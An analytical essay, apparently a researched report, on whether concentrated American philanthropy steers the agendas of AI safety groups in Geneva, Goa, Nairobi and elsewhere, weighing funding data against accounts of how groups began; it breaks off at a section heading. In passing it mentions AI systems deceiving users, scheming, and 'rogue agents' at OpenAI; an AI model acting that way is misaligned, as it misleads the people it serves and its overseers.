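# Does American Philanthropic Money Set the Agendas of AI Safety Groups in Europe, India and Africa?

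## The donors, the groups and the question

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of the field's organizations and grantmakers work in its two hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London. A non-hub group is one that works on AI safety or AI policy from anywhere else. One such group, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, works on international cooperation over AI. Two others are Digital Futures Lab in Goa, which studies how AI affects people and institutions in India, and the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which trains African researchers in AI safety and governance.

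Groups like these can choose between two broad subjects, catastrophic risk and present harms. Catastrophic risk is the danger that advanced AI causes mass death, large-scale collapse or loss of human control. Its extreme case, human extinction, is called existential risk. Donors give enough to reduce catastrophic risk that Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat this giving as a separate sector of philanthropy. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do in a given place: discrimination, surveillance, exclusion from public services, or failure in the languages people there speak.

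Some groups, including AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that investigates automated decision-making, think the two subjects compete for attention. AlgorithmWatch argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies gained from talk of extinction, partly because politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. But the two subjects overlap. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, includes AI's effect on young people in its "AI resilience" work, alongside biosecurity and model safety.

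### The donors

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and that name still appears in older grant records. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

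Coefficient's staff look for grants, investigate them and recommend them. Good Ventures, which OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* describe as a private foundation in San Francisco, awards many of those grants, and a handful of other legal entities award the rest. The couple are involved in both organizations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the boards of Coefficient's two main staff organizations and Moskovitz sits on both. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* named them as the source of most of the money for its grants and running costs. Coefficient is now recruiting other donors, but most grants "from Coefficient" are still the couple's money, spent on the advice of a professional staff. AI is only one of its causes. In November 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a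 sum for global health larger than anything Coefficient has committed to AI safety.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most complete public list of the other funders. Manifund is a small platform where people post proposals and donors choose among them, and it appears in its own list. The figures below are as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
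|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
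| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | Donations, plus a seed grant from its predecessor | $1.2M | $4M |
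| Sum of the rows | | about $566M | about $1.85B |

These are one compiler's estimates, and many are guesses based on public information. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient gives to BlueDot, which also makes grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The estimates also change, and the expected figure for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million between the summer and November.

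In a second source, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Commitments differ from annual spending. The 2026 figure, for example, includes grants that recipients will draw on over two or three years.

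Only six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and together those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Most of the others find grantees through their own research and contacts. Coefficient Giving does issue open calls, but on subjects it has chosen. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, invited applicants from anywhere in the world if their projects would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

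### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient accounts for $409 million, or 72%, of the $566 million listed for 2025. Its share was also 72% in the summer edition of the bulletin, at $400 million out of about $554 million.

That number is a little less stable than it looks. Manifund's $409 million combines $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund and $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without the general fund, the share drops to about 67%. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If all of that fell in 2025, the share without the general fund would be about 63%. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some of its grants, and including them would raise the share. A range of three fifths to three quarters is about as precise an estimate as the data allow.

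The same calculation for 2026 puts Coefficient's share at 54%. A little under half of the fall comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had published no list of its AI resilience grants. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share is 62%. The rest of the fall comes mainly from Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, whose listed giving grows faster than Coefficient's. Moskovitz has also begun to give through other channels. He is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and pledged roughly $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Counting by donor instead of by institution therefore adds about two percentage points.

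Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the field, has spent years mapping what she calls the "AI doom" ecosystem. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her updated map, of October 2026, shows a concentration close to the bulletin's, at about $2.03 billion out of $2.88 billion, or 71%. This is a useful check because she and the bulletin's compiler have opposite sympathies, but it is a loose one because her total mixes money already given with money that donors are only projected to give.

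The bulletin covers only AI safety funding. It omits foundations that fund work on present harms, so 72% of its list is a much smaller share of all the money a group in Delhi or Nairobi could apply for.

### How American the money is

Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are American, but some other donors on the list are not. Macroscopic is Swiss, and Tallinn, who made his money at Skype, is Estonian. Astralis is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, and reports that no single donor dominates its pool. The GTR fund is in Berlin, and Beckers committed €50 million to it in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Macroscopic, Astralis, GTR and Tallinn's $34 million share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round total around $244 million, or 13% of the money expected in 2026, though some of Astralis's donors may be American.

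This matters most in Europe. The Simon Institute is an Astralis grantee, and the KIRA Center, a German think tank, has received money from the foundation behind the GTR fund. No funder on the list is based in India or Africa.

European donors can have the same priorities as American ones, however. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic offered around $10 million through a call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make the arrival of advanced AI safe. The subject is closer than most to the interests of non-hub groups, but the donors still chose it, and it is still about advanced AI. A donor's nationality is therefore a poor guide to its priorities. When critics speak of American money, they usually mean a set of beliefs about which risks matter, and Tallinn and Macroscopic share many of those beliefs with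 Coefficient.

The pool of money will probably grow, and most of the new money will come from California. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the promise is not binding and names no recipients. She estimates that a separate pot is worth about $144 billion at the share price of 23 November. It consists of the company's own charitable fund, its employees' pledges and the company's match on those pledges. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027.

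Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at $370 billion and assumed that they pay out 10% a year, or $37 billion, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Nobody knows how much of that yearly sum would go to AI safety, but 5% of it would match everything the bulletin's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

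More donors would not necessarily mean more independent sources of money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Chen (2026) suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth already depends on AI. If his hunch is right, a crash in AI shares would hit the old and new donors together, and a group that had spread its income across them would be less protected than it thought.

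### Three claims in one question

The charge that donors set the agendas of non-hub groups bundles together three claims:

1. The groups depend on these donors, in the sense that they could not easily replace the money.
2. The groups' agendas lean toward catastrophic risk and away from the present harms around them.
3. The dependence causes the lean.

The concentration figures above show who gives across the whole field, but not who receives the money, so they don't establish that any particular group depends on one donor. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution. Of the other funders on the list, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give as much in all of 2026. A grant that large raises the totals considerably but doesn't show how groups in Nairobi are funded. Establishing a group's dependence would require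 knowing what share of its income comes from one donor and whether anyone else is ready to fund the same work.

A group's lean toward certain issues shows in what it publishes, teaches and lobbies for. Interpreting that lean requires comparing the group with others, since it might work on catastrophic risk because its founders care about nothing else, or because neighbouring organizations already cover surveillance and bias.

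The causal claim is the hardest to establish. A group may depend on American donors and lean toward their priorities even if the donors never changed its plans (steering), because they may have picked it for already agreeing with them (selection). A donor could also steer a group slightly while the group still spends most of its time on present harms.

The form of a grant affects how visible any influence is. A restricted grant pays for a stated project or purpose. Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) records a restricted grant of $487,000 for a reporting project called "Unmasking AI". It states that the institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has no editorial control over the reporting. The grant fixes the topic, whoever first proposed it, but leaves the findings to the journalists. Recipients may spend general support as they see fit.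 Open Philanthropy's grant records show both kinds. They list $4.1 million of general support in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and $100,000 for a single training camp at the University of California, Berkeley.

An outsider can learn the donor's topic from the title of a restricted grant and compare it with the group's earlier work. General support has no set topic, so this comparison isn't possible. Its terms give a group the most freedom, but the money runs out after one to three years, and a director who hopes for a renewal may already have an idea of what the donor wants.

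## The case that donors pull groups toward catastrophic risk

Critics of AI safety funding argue that money, skilled people and public attention are limited, so whatever goes toward preventing an unlikely disaster is unavailable to people whom AI systems already hurt. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. Applied to groups outside the hubs, the argument is that a group in Berlin or Nairobi would spend more of its time on surveillance or bias if donors did not reward work on catastrophic risk.

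Most critics object to an agenda, some object to the money behind it, and very few explain how the money produced the agenda.

### Europe

The best-known European case involves the Future of Life Institute, an American organization. In 2022 Politico reported that the institute had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the EU's AI Act, which was then still a bill. According to a summary by the Armenian outlet NEWS.am, the institute opened a three-person Brussels office in mid-2021, as debate on the bill began. Its backers included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Some people worried that the institute would distract lawmakers from more pressing problems. In an online question session, *AMA: Future of Life Institute's EU Team*, the team said its two priorities for Europe were reducing the risk (including existential risk) from increasingly powerful AI and regulating lethal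 autonomous weapons.

The case shows that donors who worry about extinction can pay for a voice in European lawmaking. It doesn't show that they changed a European group, because the institute's mission was already fixed when it arrived in Brussels. Its lobbying was broader than its critics feared. The European Commission had proposed to ban AI that manipulates people by "subliminal" means, and the institute wanted the ban to cover other kinds of manipulation too. The institute won some of its arguments against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, who advised a center-right member of the European Parliament on the bill, found the team pragmatic and expert, if sometimes too worried about the technology.

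By 2026 the concern had spread from lobbyists to the officials who enforce the law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism. This movement uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and its members are prominent among AI safety donors. Bertuzzi contrasts it with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. He writes that effective altruism's focus on catastrophe is gaining influence in the office and could affect how the EU regulates AI companies.

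That claim is about a slant in a regulator's agenda. The EU pays these officials, so donors can't influence them by threatening to withhold a grant. If donors did influence them, it was probably earlier, through the courses, fellowships and jobs that led them to the Commission. "Links" is also a vague term that could cover anything from years of work at a donor-funded institute to attendance at a few meetings.

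AlgorithmWatch makes a fuller argument about money in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025). They say they take long-term risks seriously, and they approve of companies testing whether their models could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. But they object to a debate centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human-level abilities in most domains. They also object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

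Loi and colleagues mainly object to the way longtermists multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. On this method, a 1% chance of affecting a trillion future people counts as much as a certain effect on ten billion, which is more than everyone now alive. No present harm can outweigh that, however solid the evidence for it. The probabilities come from asking experts about unprecedented events, so the multiplication makes a guess look like a measurement. They also suspect that the method favors dangers that are easy to model. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, and weakened democracies could fail to cooperate against a threat to civilization. Loi and colleagues consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and say that longtermists give it far less attention, though they concede that the suspected bias needs empirical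 study.

If donors reason this way, their money should influence groups' agendas unusually strongly. A donor who follows the calculation strictly will rank almost any plausible project on extinction above one on faulty welfare algorithms, while a donor with a mild preference for one subject might still support a good project on another. But the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, doesn't follow the calculation strictly, since it also commits large sums to global health, which benefits people alive today.

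Loi and colleagues claim that money has shifted the debate. They write that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety. In their clearest example, Open Philanthropy paid for a fellowship that placed a technology adviser with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. For European readers, they compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with a member of the European Parliament who then chairs the committee writing the EU's AI law.

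The comparison is hypothetical, and the fellowship is American. Even in that case, the paper doesn't show that Heinrich took a different position because of the adviser. It names no European group that switched subjects after receiving a grant. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest in the outcome, since it has its own funders and competes for attention with the groups it criticizes.

Worry about American money in Brussels extends well beyond AI. HCSP (2026), a French government planning body, reports that American foundations have historically been strong supporters of policy research there, but some are now withdrawing. It warns that the uncertainty could encourage outsiders to use research to interfere. This supports the claim that European think tanks depend on a few private donors, though not specifically on AI safety donors. It also suggests that a think tank can be vulnerable when American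 money leaves as well as when it arrives.

### Africa

African critics give the most concrete account of what an agenda built around catastrophic risk leaves out. Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organization, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks appear once an institution uses the system on particular people.

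Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity program that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. A UN scientific panel described errors in which translation systems turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still do this kind of damage, because the damage depends on the model's surroundings, which those tests don't examine. Orembo points out that common safety measures depend on working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, and journalists who can expose failures. A company's transparency report, for example, may change nothing in a country without institutions that can act on it.

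Orembo criticizes the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, for concentrating on model risks. The institutes often rely on voluntary agreements with AI companies for access, and Kenya is one of the few countries in the Global South that belong to their international network. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Orembo calls the institutes' concerns legitimate and never mentions donors.

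Her article therefore complicates the case for blaming philanthropy. It explains what a group in Nairobi would miss by copying the international agenda, but it also gives a reason other than funding why the group might copy it. Governments, companies and UN bodies already treat model risks as the core of AI safety, so a young researcher who wants to be heard at the UN in Geneva has a motive to work on them even without American foundation money.

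Speakers in other African discussions also place the blame elsewhere. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports on a September 2025 webinar where Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance said he thought African views were missing probably because developers don't build their models with Africa in mind. A discussion paper he presented also found gaps within Africa, where only 26.8% of the states it measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The speakers did not dismiss severe risks, and one warned that AI could already help people design toxic agents.

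EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a University of Cape Town webinar, cites present harms such as Zimbabwe's facial recognition cameras and Ugandan police profiling of activists. At the webinar, Jantina de Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when people fold it into "safety", since political problems could then start to look like technical ones.

De Vries wasn't talking about grants, but her point matters for detecting donor influence. After receiving a grant, a group could keep studying police cameras but ask how often they misidentify people instead of whether the police should have them. Counting the group's topics before and after the grant would miss this change.

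### A closed community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety field reproduces its ideas through four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that community building and research reinforce each other.

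They illustrate this with an imagined American student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and chooses a career based on them. While working at a technology company, the student keeps reading research the community shares. By the time such a person founds an organization and asks for a grant, a donor can change little about their priorities.

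They also write that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund helped bring these ideas into the mainstream in 2022 by paying for organizations, research and media. So they claim that the field's culture is closed and that donors enlarged the field, not that a grant changed any group's plans. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, yet they found the community "still going strong". This is some evidence that the community's priorities did not depend on that one donor, but it is only rough, because other donors with similar priorities, above all Open Philanthropy, were still giving.

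Campos and Schiff go further, concluding that Open Philanthropy's funding of training, conferences, fellowships and new organizations allowed it to "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". Their chapter is a history of the sector based on published sources, with no new interviews or grant data. They add that a movement with a few wealthy donors depends on them, as the Bankman-Fried scandal showed. They also suspect that close ties to AI companies could discourage the field's core organizations from funding work hostile to the industry.

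Of these works, the chapter comes closest to claiming both that groups depend on donors and that donors influence them, but it makes this claim about the sector as a whole. It doesn't examine groups in Africa or India, and it calls for interviews and further research.

The chapter also describes a debate within the field that supports the critics' case. Open Philanthropy once gave $30 million to OpenAI, and some people thought the grant had sped up dangerous research. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant might have given Open Philanthropy more say in the company's approach, including its attention to safety. They therefore thought a grant could shift a recipient's priorities even when the recipient had other sources of money. A small nonprofit with few alternatives ought to be easier to influence.

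Two studies measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, so the fields overlap more than the 83.1% figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller take no side on the distraction argument. Separate training and conferences could produce the same pattern without donors' influence.

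In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI safety has used "political and monetary influence" to shift attention, in the United States and abroad, away from harms that people suffer now. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, safety's share of the papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking ethics, which stood at 6.0% in 2025. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap exists because Silva and Oduro counted most work on social bias as ethics.

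This is good evidence that safety research pays little attention to present harms, but the study contains no funding data and so can't say why. Some of its other results fit poorly with a story of donors diverting a field toward catastrophe:

- Ethics didn't shrink. It kept a share of roughly 5% to 7%, and its yearly output almost quadrupled, from 318 papers to 1,213. It might have grown faster without competition from safety, but the data show no exodus.
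- Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous abilities or biological risk. Most studied how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave.
- Only 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers (1%) were mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives. Researchers who work on present harms neglect these places too, so money for catastrophic risk can't be the whole explanation.

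The conference papers are also an imperfect guide to non-hub groups, because a count of papers leaves out policy work and training, which make up much of what the Simon Institute and the ILINA Program do.

### The causal claim at its strongest

The critics' observations fit together into a better argument than most of them make individually. It requires no donor who gives orders.

Suppose that a few donors pay for courses and fellowships about catastrophic risk, and that some of the graduates start groups in Nairobi, Delhi or Brussels. These groups need money, but most of the large AI safety funders don't take general applications, so directors have to infer what funders want from past grants, the subjects of open calls and conversations with people who have been funded. When planning the next year's work, a director may propose an evaluation of advanced models because it seems more likely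 to win support than a study of credit scoring, and she may come to think it more important. An outsider would find no instruction from the funders, because the director anticipated what they wanted.

More money could strengthen the effect. As the available grants get larger, a director gains more by being visible to grantmakers and gives up more by spending a year on something that only people nearby will notice. Groups that fit the donors' interests hire staff and grow, while others rely on volunteers or close.

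That last step can happen through selection alone, without any group changing its agenda. Nairobi could still end up with many paid experts on loss of control over AI and few on digital identity. Critics who care mainly about which problems get attention can reasonably object in either case. The claim that donors *set the agendas* of existing groups is narrower and requires evidence that a group's agenda changed.

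Campos and Schiff describe the standard that effective altruists apply to their own grants. The effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If Alice receives money for a research project, she might have done the work anyway, or Bob might have done it in her place. The same standard suits the charge against donors. If an Indian group used to investigate errors in welfare payments and now tests advanced models, a critic who blames a donor would have to show that the group changed course after it received the money or began to hope for it. The critic would also have to show that the group would otherwise have stayed with welfare payments, or at least moved to something other than testing advanced models.

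The second part is difficult because so much else changed at the same time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and interest in advanced AI rose almost everywhere. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety's share of conference papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. An Indian group that turned to advanced AI in those years may have been responding to the same news as everyone else.

If money drives the choice of subject, it should usually arrive, or at least be on offer, before the work begins, so timing offers a little evidence of donor influence. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared grants with research attention and found large mismatches. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In governance, where several of the non-hub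 groups work, funding ran ahead of publications, which is closer to the pattern critics would expect. But donors may have paid early for work that researchers already wanted to do. The same analysis found that government money had overtaken philanthropy around 2023, which weakens the idea that a few private donors control the whole field, though it doesn't show that a small group in Nairobi has other funders to apply to.

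The most direct evidence would be a director's account, with dates and documents, of dropping a project on present harms because the available donors wouldn't fund it. Directors who still need those donors have good reason not to say so publicly, so their silence is only weak evidence that nothing happened, and it doesn't show that something did. Testimony from a former director, an abandoned proposal, or plans written before and after a conversation with a grantmaker would be much more useful. If another organization in the same city took over the abandoned work, the donor changed one group's agenda without reducing the attention that present harms received there.

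## The case that groups set their own agendas

The simplest reply to the critics is that founders began working on catastrophic risk before any donor paid them to. Money may still have kept the work going or changed its direction later, so this reply applies only to how a group began.

### How ILINA began

In 2021, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community building in the effective altruism movement, gave $5,000 to Cecil Abungu, a legal scholar who coordinates the ILINA Program in Nairobi (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021, *May-August 2021*). The grant covered his own time and the final meeting of a course on effective altruism for African university students. The course had probably already begun if it needed money for its final meeting, so Abungu seems to have been teaching these ideas before the fund paid him.

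Open Philanthropy recommended a grant almost sixty times as large, $294,000, for a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa. The grant record has no date, but when ILINA Program (2024) invited applications for that year, it had been running a seminar and a fellowship for two years, so both began after the course. Donors seem to have enlarged a project whose direction Abungu had already chosen.

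The dates are weaker evidence on AI specifically. Effective altruism also covers global poverty and animal welfare, and in 2024 ILINA was still recruiting fellows to work on animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. So Abungu adopted the movement's way of choosing problems early, but he may have settled on AI later, when money for it was growing. Even the $5,000 wasn't entirely separate from the largest donor, because the infrastructure fund had won $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and its managers expected to need more.

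Abungu knew of an alternative to working on catastrophic risk, because he also studies a present harm. According to *Cecil Abungu*, a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, his recent research covers algorithmic discrimination as well as catastrophic risk and traditional African thought on the long-term future. He may have built ILINA around catastrophic risk because he thought it more important or more neglected. He may also have found that it was the only one of his interests donors would pay to turn into an organization.

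### Reasons that start from local conditions

Abungu has also explained why he thinks the subject matters in poorer countries. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) discuss systems that could match or outdo people at economically valuable work. They expected such systems within five to ten years. They name six dangers, and only the last is that AI escapes human control and causes mass death or extinction.

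The other five depend on weaknesses that many of these countries already have. Their exports rely on cheap labor, for example. Foreign companies that now outsource telemarketing or IT support could automate the work and bring it home, and better robots could later let them do the same with factory jobs. In countries with frequent wars, AI weapons could make the fighting far more destructive. Where institutions are weak, AI could help a repressive government stay in power. The last two are large-scale manipulation and the further subordination of local cultures.

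Abungu and colleagues concede that existing systems may already cause versions of these harms. But they think future systems will cause much worse ones, so general concern about AI is not enough. They want people who care about the Global South to try to influence how companies develop the most capable systems. Liz Orembo starts with how banks, clinics and governments use the systems they have. She and Abungu's group disagree more about where to intervene than about whom to protect.

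The paper is good evidence that ILINA's agenda is not just a copy of a Californian one. The paper's publisher, the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, gets support from the Canadian and Ontario governments and the businessman Jim Balsillie. But several of the authors had ties to institutions in the field's usual network, including Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

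ILINA describes itself more narrowly when it asks for money. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA Program's funding request on Manifund, proposes to pay each fellow $12,000 and to help talented Africans do "high-impact AI x risk work" (existential risk). The request doesn't mention wages, wars or weak institutions. It is a few sentences long and written for donors, so the difference may be only in presentation. If so, anyone who judges the group by its funding requests will overestimate how much it focuses on extinction.

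Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, gave a broader account at a webinar in February 2025. In the transcript, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), she defines AI safety as work to prevent societal harm from advanced systems, including current risks that could grow. In Africa, she said, this also means dealing with poverty, recurring conflict and weak state institutions. The dependence she mentioned was on AI companies, which decide on their own which parts of their models to release and to whom. She also described the lack of money for AI safety in Africa as an obstacle.

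### Working without grants

Some African organizers do this work with hardly any donor money. Oladimeji, an organizer in Ibadan, Nigeria, writes in *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post, that there is almost no funding for AI safety in Africa. The people who work on it "can be counted on two hands", and most of them fit it around other work. Oladimeji helps run courses in Nigeria on alignment, failures of human oversight and catastrophic risk. Most participants are new to these ideas and ask why nobody told them about the subject earlier.

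The critics fear that the hubs export too much of their agenda, while Oladimeji thinks the hubs have left Africa out. In the post, Oladimeji argues that weak regulators can themselves lead to catastrophe, because people could gradually lose control over AI where no institution can check it, and describes disinformation and government surveillance as early stages of that process. Oladimeji also builds language tools for mental health care in Hausa, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and sees a model's failure to understand distress in those languages as an alignment problem.

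The participants' question is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had joined a course on AI safety and were probably more open to the subject than most Nigerians. People can also find a topic gripping once they hear about it, even if they had no interest in it before.

Oladimeji also complicates it in comments under the post, writing that Nigerian officials find talk of existential risk abstract and Western. They respond at once to economic sovereignty, and above all to the fear that the value of Nigerian labor and data will end up in San Francisco. A group that took its agenda from these officials would start with jobs and data. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* instead invites research on how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. Oladimeji doesn't think a group has to choose between the two, because an official who understands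 how oversight fails can protect citizens now and contribute more to international negotiations.

AI Safety Nigeria, the group through which Oladimeji works, says in its funding request, *Learn & Launch*, that it had raised little or no unrestricted money in the previous twelve months. It relied on volunteers and donated help, and in December 2025 it ran its first training series without outside funding. It had also organized a national summit at which the head of the government's IT agency spoke. AI Safety East Africa, another volunteer group, had trained 40 people from six countries, 22 of whom finished the program, by the time it asked for money to keep operating. In *Building AI Safety Capacity in Zambia Through Community*, the organizer's reason for starting a group there is that people in much of Africa have few chances to learn about AI safety.

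Months of unpaid work by volunteers are good evidence that a group can take up this agenda before a donor funds it. They are weaker evidence that the group chose the agenda without donors in mind, since a founder may work unpaid now in the hope of a grant later. AI Safety Nigeria's funding request is full of terms that effective altruist donors use, such as "option value" and "counterfactual impact". But two of the three leaders it introduces also hold roles in effective altruism groups, in South Africa and Nigeria. They probably learned the vocabulary there and would use it whether or not they needed a grant.

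The founder of a newer project planned for this audience. CAIRN's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* sets out a six-month plan to turn an idea into a "fundable" organization. The founder intended to publish a framework for democratic coordination on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, partly to signal rigor to that community. The plan also calls for at least 20 conversations with funders, researchers and others. This does not mean that the founder changed subjects, because people routinely publish where they hope colleagues will notice them. But if a group holds 20 such conversations before settling its program, funders have many chances to shape it without asking for anything.

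Sometimes the donor sets the agenda openly. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town that ended in April 2026, with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The organizers explain in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* that fellows will mainly work on topics in line with the foundation's research objectives, such as safety in systems with many AI agents. Other funders could support fellows on different subjects. Funders could therefore choose the subjects, although AI Safety South Africa was free to turn the project down and may have wanted exactly this program.

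### European rules about money

Some European groups try to protect their independence with formal rules. CFG, a Brussels think tank on emerging technologies, separates its core funding from its funding for particular programs. CFG's *Our funding* lists the Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation as the sources of its seed money. The Dreamery money comes from CFG's co-founder Steven Schuurman, who has a long record of giving in Europe. The two grants cover baseline costs for five years. CFG refuses donations from political parties and doesn't take its main funding from governments or companies.

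Under this arrangement, CFG could refuse an AI safety donor's request to drop a subject, lose the grant and still pay its basic costs. The arrangement offers less protection against growth in one direction, because a think tank whose core costs are safe will still hire more people in the areas where it can raise program money. Supporters of specific CFG programs include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Readers can't always tell whose priorities such a grant reflects, because the Silicon Valley foundation manages accounts for many individual donors, and CFG doesn't say which of them is behind its grant.

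CAIDP Europe, which works on AI policy, has a stricter rule. Its *Funding policy* rules out any funding relationship that "may influence its priorities, policy positions, advocacy efforts" or choice of regions. Read literally, that would exclude almost every restricted grant, since each one makes some work easier to do than other work. In practice, the staff must judge which influence is serious, and they are the people most likely to miss that they are anticipating what funders want. An outsider would learn more from a record of the offers they had declined under the policy than from the policy's wording.

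### The donors' account

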